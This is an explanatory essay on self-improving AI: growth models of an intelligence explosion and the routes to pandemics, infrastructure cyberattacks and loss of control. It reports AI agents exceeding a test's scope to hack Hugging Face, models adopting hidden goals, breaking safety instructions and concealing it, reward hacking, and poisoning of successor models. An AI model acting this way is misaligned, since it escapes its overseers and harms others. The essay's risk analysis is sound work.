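# Pandemics, cyberattacks on essential services and loss of control as risks of self-improving AI

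## What self-improving AI is and which disasters are feared

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that does the research and engineering needed to build better AI. People did nearly all of this work until a few years ago, but the companies that build the most advanced systems now give a growing share of it to those systems. Researchers, governments and some of the companies' own senior staff have warned about the possible consequences, and three disasters recur in their warnings. The first is a pandemic that somebody starts with AI help. The second is a wave of cyberattacks that knocks out essential services: electricity, water, health care, fuel, payments, communications and the systems that run them. The third is loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own.

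Warnings sometimes understate how hard it is to judge whether self-improvement makes these disasters more likely, and some of the confusion comes from the vocabulary.

### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. It is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong.

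*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of building an AI system. Developers first collect and clean the data, an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months, and acquires broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the reward needs no human judge. Developers alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specification. They then combine it with other software, release it and keep correcting it. If that software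 lets the model plan and use tools, such as a computer terminal or a web browser, over many steps, the result is an agent. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

That production process leaves out most of a research department's daily work. Somebody has to think of a change worth trying (such as a new way to clean the data or a different reward), write the code, test the idea on a small model, read the results and decide whether to include the change in the next big training run. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

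Within AI development, AI has taken on more of the engineering than of the research. According to Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code that the company adopts, and an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are adopted. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it a little text and access to the computers. In about two hours Claude traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two to three days. In research, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at an experiment that someone else has specified well, but it is much weaker at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. These are Anthropic's judgements of its own product, though a company has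 less reason to exaggerate its product's weaknesses than its strengths.

AI can also do some of the work of training and testing new models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports that it uses agents in training, evaluating and securing future models, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a warning that 22 researchers signed in September 2026. But even if an agent sets up, monitors and repairs a training run, the run still takes time. Chan and colleagues estimate that current runs take up to three months or more. Improving hardware takes even longer, because new chips and data centres take years to manufacture and build. The paper therefore concentrates on software, meaning better data, algorithms, code and research methods, which a company can use in its own laboratory almost at once.

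### Automation, recursion and explosion

AI R&D automation means using AI to do the research and engineering work of AI development. A laboratory can automate any share of this work, and the term does not imply any particular rate of improvement in the resulting models.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, compares it to a line of descent. Someone asks a current AI to create a better "child", then asks that child to create a child of its own. Zittrain adds that somebody has to decide what counts as "better", and if each generation is allowed to revise the answer, descendants a few generations later could be very different from the original.

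The word "self" in "self-improving AI" is misleading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that agents, people, automated tests and data centres can form the loop together, so it need not involve one program rewriting its own code. The loop is self-improving when improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. A greater AI share of the work does not show this by itself. For example, a faster piece of training code saves money, but the next model may be no better at research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise uses "self" only to describe the structure of the process, and does not claim that the system has a self.

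Writers disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the term "recursive self-improvement" applies. Anthropic uses it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. A claim that a company has begun recursive self-improvement could therefore be true in Ord's sense but false in Anthropic's. The plain definition, AI building better AI that builds better AI, doesn't specify how much of the work people still do, so anyone who uses it ought to say.

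Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

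Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but he was already worried about control. He added that this holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* omits this condition from its quotation, while Scribner (2026) includes it in *What "RSI" means*.

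The modern version replaces Good's single machine with a workforce of AI systems. Frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at research and if they cost about as much to run as today's systems. These systems would build more capable and efficient successors, which would enlarge the workforce again. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which the paper models with a growth equation.

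Automation can go a long way without any of this happening. Anthropic describes a future in which AI does most of the development work while people still set the research directions and judge the results, and it thinks the evidence currently points there. Progress would then be limited by Amdahl's law, a principle from computing which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up cap the pace of the whole. If people must still do half of the work at the old speed, the whole process can go at most twice as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as the people who review code became the new bottleneck when agents produced more of it.

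Recursive self-improvement can also fall short of an explosion. Ord's definition deliberately includes loops that only speed up progress by some multiple and loops whose gains soon fade. Scribner describes critics who go further and think the companies' recent milestones show automated coding, with little bearing on runaway progress. Many AI researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion altogether, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

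An intelligence explosion is also tricky to define precisely, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that leaves the task to future work. Unless a definition specifies how much acceleration counts, how long it must last and how progress is measured, two people could watch the same year of AI development and disagree about whether an explosion had taken place.

### The September 2026 warning

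The paper by Chan and colleagues appeared on 28 September 2026 and drew attention mostly because of its signatories. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton; Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The last three signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Most of the other authors work at universities and research institutes.

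People inside the companies can see automation that outsiders cannot, so the signatures are good evidence that well-placed people take the possibility seriously. But the paper's figures on automation come largely from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Clark co-wrote the Anthropic account it draws on, so the signatures are not an independent check on those figures.

One of the signatories' fears is that dangers advanced AI would bring anyway could arrive years earlier, before society has worked out how to avoid them or adapt. The paper refers broadly to biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by GovAI, the research centre where Chan works, is more specific and names AI-enabled pandemics and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The paper also describes a risk particular to automated research.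 As people do less of the work, they could lose both the chance to notice that something has gone wrong and the expertise to fix it. The paper also warns of large-scale labour disruption and of power concentrating in whichever company, state or branch of government pulls ahead.

For the disasters, the paper relies heavily on earlier work, including the review by Bengio and colleagues. Its own analysis is mainly about speed, which it openly treats as uncertain. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, fairly sums up the paper's position as "far from certain". The paper lists frictions that could slow or prevent an explosion: ideas get harder to find, computing power and data run short, some tasks resist automation, and some processes take time. It describes the evidence on computing power as mixed. It has no direct evidence on how much slow processes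 such as training runs would delay progress, and no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. According to the paper, current productivity gains have not reached the level an explosion would need, though newer systems are likely approaching it.

Even an explosion might not bring the feared harms. Chan and colleagues write that AI could become superhuman in narrow subjects such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the spread of new technology, and AI might speed up safety research. Chan and colleagues still ask governments to prepare now, proposing measures from mandatory reporting to limits on the pace of progress, because they think it would be too late to prepare once an explosion had begun. Zittrain told the Gazette that anyone with a firm timetable strikes him as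 "deluded or selling something", though he also said that some of the most aggressive guesses about AI from 10 or 15 years ago have come true.

### Misuse and loss of control

The three disasters differ in whether someone has to intend them. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses AI to cause. An AI-assisted pandemic or an attack on a power grid is usually misuse, because a person has chosen the goal, even though AI may supply knowledge, write code or carry out steps of the plan. Bengio and colleagues therefore classify cyberattacks and biological weapons as malicious use.

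Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, in the same part of their review as unreliable software, because it could happen without anyone intending harm. The usual worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Zittrain notes that some safety researchers are less afraid of a machine that hates people than of one that has its own goals and finds people in the way. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, *with no clear path to regaining it*. An agent that disobeys an instruction and is then switched off does not meet that standard, even if it misbehaved badly.

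The categories overlap because a system outside human control could itself launch a cyberattack or help to cause a pandemic, without any malicious person being involved. A cyberattack of this kind has already happened. In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond the scope of a test and hacked the company, which hosts AI models. Deliberate misuse and loss of control also require different safeguards. A model that refuses dangerous requests provides some protection against would-be attackers, but none against a system that acts without a request. Close supervision of a laboratory's own agents does not prevent an outsider from using an obedient model to cause harm.

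For each disaster, we therefore need to ask separately whether it could happen with AI at a given level of ability and whether self-improvement makes it more likely or harder to prevent. An experiment showing that novices do better at laboratory work with a chatbot than with a search engine would help answer the first question, whether or not AI had helped build the chatbot. A company's figure for the share of its research done by AI helps answer the second, but only partly, because a larger share does not by itself mean that dangerous abilities arrive sooner or that defenders have less time.

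Some of the danger exists even without self-improvement. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI abilities stay at their mid-2026 level, and cites software security as an early sign. Within weeks, its Mythos Preview model had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important systems, and the main difficulty for defenders had shifted from finding vulnerabilities to patching them fast enough.

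## Mathematical models of AI that speeds up AI research

When AI does AI research, two factors have opposite effects on progress. Better AI adds to the research workforce, which speeds up progress. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last. Economists have long studied the second effect in ordinary industries, and researchers have adapted one of their equations to work out which effect would be stronger.

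### The growth equation

Let A stand for the level of AI software. The simplest way to measure it is by efficiency: if A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many copies of an equally capable system. Let L stand for research effort, such as the number of researchers at work. Ord and Chan and colleagues both start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe innovation in general:

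dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Ord explains that λ is normally lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

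(dA/dt)/A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

If L stays the same and β is above zero, growth slows as A rises. That matches experience in fields from agriculture to drug development, where the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The number of AI researchers those chips can run is proportional to A, so L is too. Putting that into the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it is smaller, progress slows down. Modellers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, so that progress accelerates when r is above 1, slows when r is below 1 and continues at a steady exponential rate when r is exactly 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1+λ−β, though it passes 1 at the same point.)

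Suppose the first doubling of A takes six months. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, so the doubling time falls to three months after ten doublings. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so the doubling time rises to twelve months after ten doublings. Ten doublings improve A roughly a thousandfold, which takes a little under four years in the first case and about seven in the second.

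The two cases look almost the same at the start. The second doubling takes 5.6 months in one and 6.4 months in the other, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely.

Progress that is slowing can also be very fast if it starts from a high speed. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year before progress slows to a more ordinary pace.

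### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so researchers estimate r from historical data. In the equation, growth holds steady only if L^λ rises at the same rate as A^β. In that case, r equals the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. If a field's algorithms doubled in efficiency three times while its workforce doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

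Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch measured how quickly the computing power needed for a given result fell, and used the number of researchers in the field to represent effort. For image recognition between 2012 and 2022, its central estimate of r is 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of algorithm are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson consider these four less relevant to frontier AI than image recognition.

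They then adjust the figures by judgement. Techniques applied after the main training run might raise r by up to a factor of two, and gains in what AI can do, rather than how efficiently it does it, might plausibly double it again. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But the historical gains came while computing power was growing fast, so they cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. These adjustments are larger than the distance between 1.4 and 1, so the answer depends on judgement at least as much as on data. Eth and Davidson conclude that accelerating progress is "at least decently likely", and that nobody can be confident either way.

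Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1, one to 0.38. Chan and colleagues illustrate these values with the average exponents, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. With these inputs, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

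That λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas Jones's model assumes that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years instead. The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but the pace depends on the difference between λ and β, so two people can agree on r and still expect quite different speeds.

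### Computing power, stubborn tasks and data

The basic equation includes only researchers as an input, but AI research also needs chips to run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. With the same number of chips, a million AI researchers might achieve little more than a thousand would, because they would have to wait to run their experiments.

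How much this matters depends on whether research labour can replace computing power. If it can, AI researchers could compensate for scarce chips by designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. If the two are complements, so that each is of little use without more of the other, extra researchers would soon be idle. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. Chan and colleagues conclude from their work that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

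Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. The benefit is limited because better software also makes the main training runs more efficient. Chan and colleagues point out that if useful experiments have to keep up with those runs, they will still need just as much computing power relative to them. A stronger reply is that small experiments can sometimes predict results at a larger scale. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Nobody knows how far such extrapolation can go.

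Some tasks may also resist automation, in which case Amdahl's law limits the gains. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which AI can improve only one of the two processes an AI system depends on. Progress speeds up briefly, then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Limited room for improvement has a similar effect. For example, code that already uses chips at 50% of their potential can get only twice as fast. However, Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and others in which automation overcomes such bottlenecks if it spreads quickly enough across both software and hardware research.

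Progress may also accelerate in only some subjects. AI can generate its own practice material in mathematics and programming because answers can be checked automatically, and AI research also offers many quick, automatic tests. Biology depends more on slow and costly physical experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. So AI could quickly get better at writing software, which is relevant to cyberattacks, without improving as much at biology, which is relevant to pandemics.

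### Training runs and Ord's argument about generation time

When r is above 1 in the growth equation, each doubling of A takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. In the example with r = 1.2, A would reach infinity after about seven and a half years, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this to happen, but he thinks the equation makes even approaching it look too easy.

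Ord objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. AI improves in steps. A laboratory has to design a change, train or adjust a system and put the result to work before the next round can benefit. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. Each generation adds a finite amount, however large. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, even just a minute, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, so A is still finite on that date.

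A singularity therefore requires generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. If successive generations take one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total grows without limit and no singularity occurs. The size of the improvement in each generation hardly matters, as long as the improvements add up without limit.

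Eth and Davidson had suggested that laboratories could use part of a gain in software efficiency to shorten training runs. If software becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, a laboratory could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to build a more powerful system. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a long way but considers it highly unlikely that they could come arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves. Better pre-training takes months, and a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades.

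Ord finds a path with several phases more plausible. Growth would speed up as machines replaced people and generation times fell, continue at a fast exponential rate once generation times could fall no further, and then level off near some limit. Such a path rules out very little of what people fear. Ord notes that if automation made research just ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

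### Software, chip design and chip production

The models so far assume a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) drops this assumption and adds two feedback loops to the one in software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so that each chip can do more. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories, so that more chips are made.

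| Loop | Main delay | Rough chance that it accelerates by itself | Rough room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models (months) | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Fitting new designs into factories and making the chips (many months) | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new factories (years) | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold with energy captured on Earth |

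The percentages are informal judgements that leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. They imply that the loop that would start last is also the most likely to accelerate. Computing power per dollar has doubled about five times for each doubling of hardware research, a better return than most estimates for software. Chip production depends even less on new ideas. As long as raw materials hold out, doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, and any improvement in their design raises the return above one for one.

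The loops also add to each other. Forethought estimates a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would accelerate, and a 90% chance that all three loops together would. An explosion could therefore still happen if r for software were below 1, but it would probably be slower. It would probably also be easier to detect early, because chip production involves suppliers in several countries.

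### Is the loop already strong enough?

The models so far describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also calculate how strong the feedback is today. They ask whether AI progress is in *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the computing power for training and other outside inputs stopped growing. It would do so if the product of three numbers were greater than 1:

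- the return to research, which is r again, except that effort now includes computing power as well as people
- the proportional increase in research effort from one extra unit of AI capability
- the extra capability from a given proportional increase in software efficiency

For the first number, they use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Laboratories' staff and computing power have both been growing by very roughly the same factor, so the return is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Based on historical data, the third number is about 6.5. The product is then above 1 only if the second number is greater than about 0.15 (1 divided by 6.5), which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point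 higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

The actual figure appears to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's engineers began reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

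Even 9% is probably too high for that period. The engineers were estimating their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues consider a fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. A laboratory's output also rises by less than its engineers' speed-up, because experiments still need chips. The engineers' survey concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the figures do not quite match. On the other hand, an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase, and the most recent points matter most for what happens next.

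The threshold is just as uncertain as the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year when every stage of development is counted. In the same formula, that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which AI would already have reached. Another of their listed estimates, 2.5 times a year, raises it to about 18%. The finding that AI has not reached the threshold therefore depends on which published estimate of algorithmic progress is used.

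In a July note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They think the link from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calculation also leaves out money. More capable AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data to build still more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues write equations for this economic loop but do not estimate its strength, partly because they expect it to be slower. They consider it self-evident that the loop already operates inside AI companies.

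### What the models cannot show

The biggest weakness is that every estimate of r comes from a period when people did the research. To apply it to automated research, modellers have to assume that more or better AI systems act like a larger number of human researchers. This assumption could be badly wrong in either direction. A million mediocre AI researchers might never have the idea that one brilliant person would, while a small improvement in the quality of their ideas might help more than a large increase in the number of AI researchers. Modellers can't check the assumption against historical data, because no field has ever replaced its researchers with copies of an AI system.

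Computing power grew very quickly during the same period, which makes it hard to tell how much researchers contributed. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs but only modest ones in small runs. Researchers invented it, but its large gains depended on having enough chips. If many advances are like this, the historical r is too high for a world where the stock of chips is fixed or grows slowly. However, most estimates ignore improvements made after pre-training, which biases them downward.

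The measurements are crude. Chan and colleagues point out that Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who publish papers. Existing estimates also track the cost of training a model, whereas the number of AI systems a laboratory can use as researchers depends on the cost of running them. Economists have tested equations of this type on growth of a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would be far faster, and at that speed some problems may have to be solved one after another, no matter how many researchers are available.

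Ord shows that measuring acceleration over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one already knows the form of the equation, because feedback can later weaken or strengthen. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a related conclusion using a reproduction number, as in models of epidemics. If the number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. AI research can pass that point before anyone notices a speed-up, and progress can also be rapid for other reasons while the number is still below 1.

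Better data would narrow some of these gaps. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much laboratories spend on running AI systems for their own research, a main quantity in their model. The best test of the compute bottleneck would be to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but that would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

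## How faster AI progress could lead to each disaster

The growth models concern how fast AI software might improve. Other things have to happen before better software leads to infections or cuts off a city's water, and AI can help with some of them much more than with others.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 90% chance of finding the knowledge needed for an attack but only a 2% chance of getting the laboratory work right. The chance of doing both is 1.8%. An AI system that supplied the knowledge perfectly would raise that overall chance to 2%, while one that raised the chance of laboratory success to 10% would raise the overall chance to 9%. AI help therefore matters most at the steps where attackers usually fail. It could also increase the danger by making an attack look easy enough that more people try.

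### From intent to a pandemic

A deliberate pandemic requires someone who wants to cause one. Few people do, and AI does little to change that, though it might encourage someone who would otherwise have given up. Intent is also hard to detect. *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with research on making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, but acknowledged that the same research could lead to better vaccines.

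A chatbot helps most obviously with the knowledge step. It can explain technical papers, combine findings from different fields and answer follow-up questions. AI might also go beyond the published literature. The Los Angeles Times reports that the think tank RAND sees potential for AI to transform the design of synthetic pathogens. But somebody would still have to make and test a pathogen to find out whether its design works.

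To begin the physical work, an attacker has to obtain materials and equipment from suppliers, who can refuse to sell. Laboratory skill, including noticing when an experiment has gone wrong, comes largely from practice. AI can discuss a failed experiment with a novice, and researchers have begun to measure in laboratory trials how much that helps. Production then raises problems of quantity and stability that small experiments do not. Better software cannot make cells grow much faster. Laboratory robots could eventually do some of the handwork, but an attacker would still need access to them.

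Somebody also has to release the agent. In RAND's outline of such an attack, people rather than autonomous AI still oversee and carry out the attack. After the release, the attacker has little left to do, with or without AI. Whether a local outbreak becomes a pandemic depends on how easily the agent spreads, how many people are already immune and how people behave.

The last step is a failed response, and here AI could help the defenders. In the COVID-19 pandemic, however, an AI system that designed Moderna's vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days. Moderna settled on the design within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Trials, manufacturing and review took up almost all of the time from then until American regulators authorised the vaccine in December.

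### From a software weakness to a failed service

The early steps of a cyberattack happen on computers, so AI can carry out more of them itself. It can search software for weaknesses, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview already finds them faster than defenders can patch them. AI can also try to enter thousands of organisations at once, through unpatched machines or messages that trick employees. Once inside, an attacker has to move from one account or machine to the next until it reaches something important. Researchers are testing how far AI agents get on simulated networks. Monitoring may catch an intruder at this stage, and a well-designed network gives each account access to very little.

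The attack gets harder at the industrial control systems, the computers that operate pumps, valves and power switches. Many utilities separate these from their office networks. The equipment is often old, and its arrangement differs from plant to plant. AI can read the manuals quickly, but they do not describe how a particular plant has connected its equipment.

Causing physical damage is harder still, because the attacker has to understand the process that the computers control. Mechanical safety devices may stop a machine before it breaks, and operators can often switch to manual control. An attacker who only wants to stop the service may not need to cause physical damage, since a company that no longer trusts its computers may shut the service down itself.

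A failure at one plant becomes a national disaster only if it spreads to services that depend on the plant, as when a long power cut stops water pumps and phone masts. AI adds to this risk mainly because it could attack many utilities at once, leaving them all in need of the same repair crews and spare parts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do billions of dollars of damage. Some experts told the Associated Press that the internet is too fragmented for this and called the idea far-fetched.

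Even so, shared systems are a weak point. Three International Monetary Fund authors warn in a May 2026 article, reposted by DebateUS's *AI Daily*, that extreme losses from a cyber incident could leave financial firms short of funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets.

Recovery can be slow even when nothing is physically broken. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but many airlines and hospitals took days to recover, partly because staff had to repair machines by hand. Recovery takes much longer when equipment is damaged. Replacing a large power transformer can take a year or more, and AI cannot shorten that wait much until it also speeds up factories.

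### From a misaligned aim to loss of control

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, lists three conditions under which people could lose control of an AI system. Its goal is misaligned, it has enough capability to act on that goal, and its environment does not stop it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the United Nations panel, named these conditions when he presented its first brief.

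A model can develop a misaligned goal during training without anyone programming it. If the automatic test used in reinforcement learning rewards tricks as well as real solutions, training reinforces the tricks, and the model may learn to pursue the score instead of the task. The panel's brief concludes that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

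AI progress changes capability more directly than it changes the other two conditions. A weak system with a bad goal is only an unreliable product. A system that programs better is usually also better at getting past security software, and one that plans better can keep a hidden plan going for longer.

The environment includes the agent's tools, its permissions, its internet access and the monitoring around it. People choose all of this, so it is the easiest condition to change. An agent with no route to the internet cannot attack anything there, however skilled it is. But a capable agent may find a route its operators did not know about. According to Bengio, all three conditions were present in the Hugging Face breach. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws the immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The Panel does not predict severe loss of control,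 but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

Self-improvement can also pass flaws from one AI system to its successors. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of the next one. A system that writes training code, generates practice material and grades the results has many opportunities to do so, deliberately or not. If an AI grader overlooks one kind of cheating, it will reward that cheating in the model it helps to train, and the new model may become the next grader.

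People could break this cycle by checking the work, but they may check less and less of it. Paul Christiano, who led AI safety work for the US government from 2024 to 2026, expects people to find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow. He thinks they will have to rely on AI to review AI, BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports. That helps only if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the AI it reviews. Two reviewers who each miss one flaw in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their errors are unrelated, but two copies of the same model may miss the same flaws and so still miss one in ten.

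Loss of control has fewer physical obstacles than a pandemic, at least at first, because all these steps can take place inside a data centre. The system still needs chips and electricity, which people own and can switch off, so loss of control would become irreversible only if the system could stop them from doing so. Chan and colleagues suggest this could happen if capable systems keep running outside their operators' computers and form networks that are hard to contain.

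Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, think loss of control would most likely emerge gradually. They propose a warning scale from 0, for normal operation, to 5, where control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work and harm is large-scale. Level 4 already includes widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence that systems are strategically hiding what they do. If they are right, people should have warning, provided someone is watching for these signs and has the authority to act.

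### The timing argument

Self-improvement adds to all three dangers mainly by leaving less time to deal with them. Governments and companies would have less time to agree to slow down or forgo a dangerous technology, as Chan and colleagues point out, and society would have less time to adapt to it. Adaptation can't always keep pace with AI, because vaccines need trials and factories, patches have to reach every vulnerable machine, and manufacturers have to supply spare equipment. A method of oversight that works on one model may also fail on the next. The order of events matters too, since a model that can help with biological weapons is more dangerous if it arrives before adequate safeguards against misuse.

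In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI that accelerates research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction. They also think people cannot always leave the resulting problems for later AI systems to solve.

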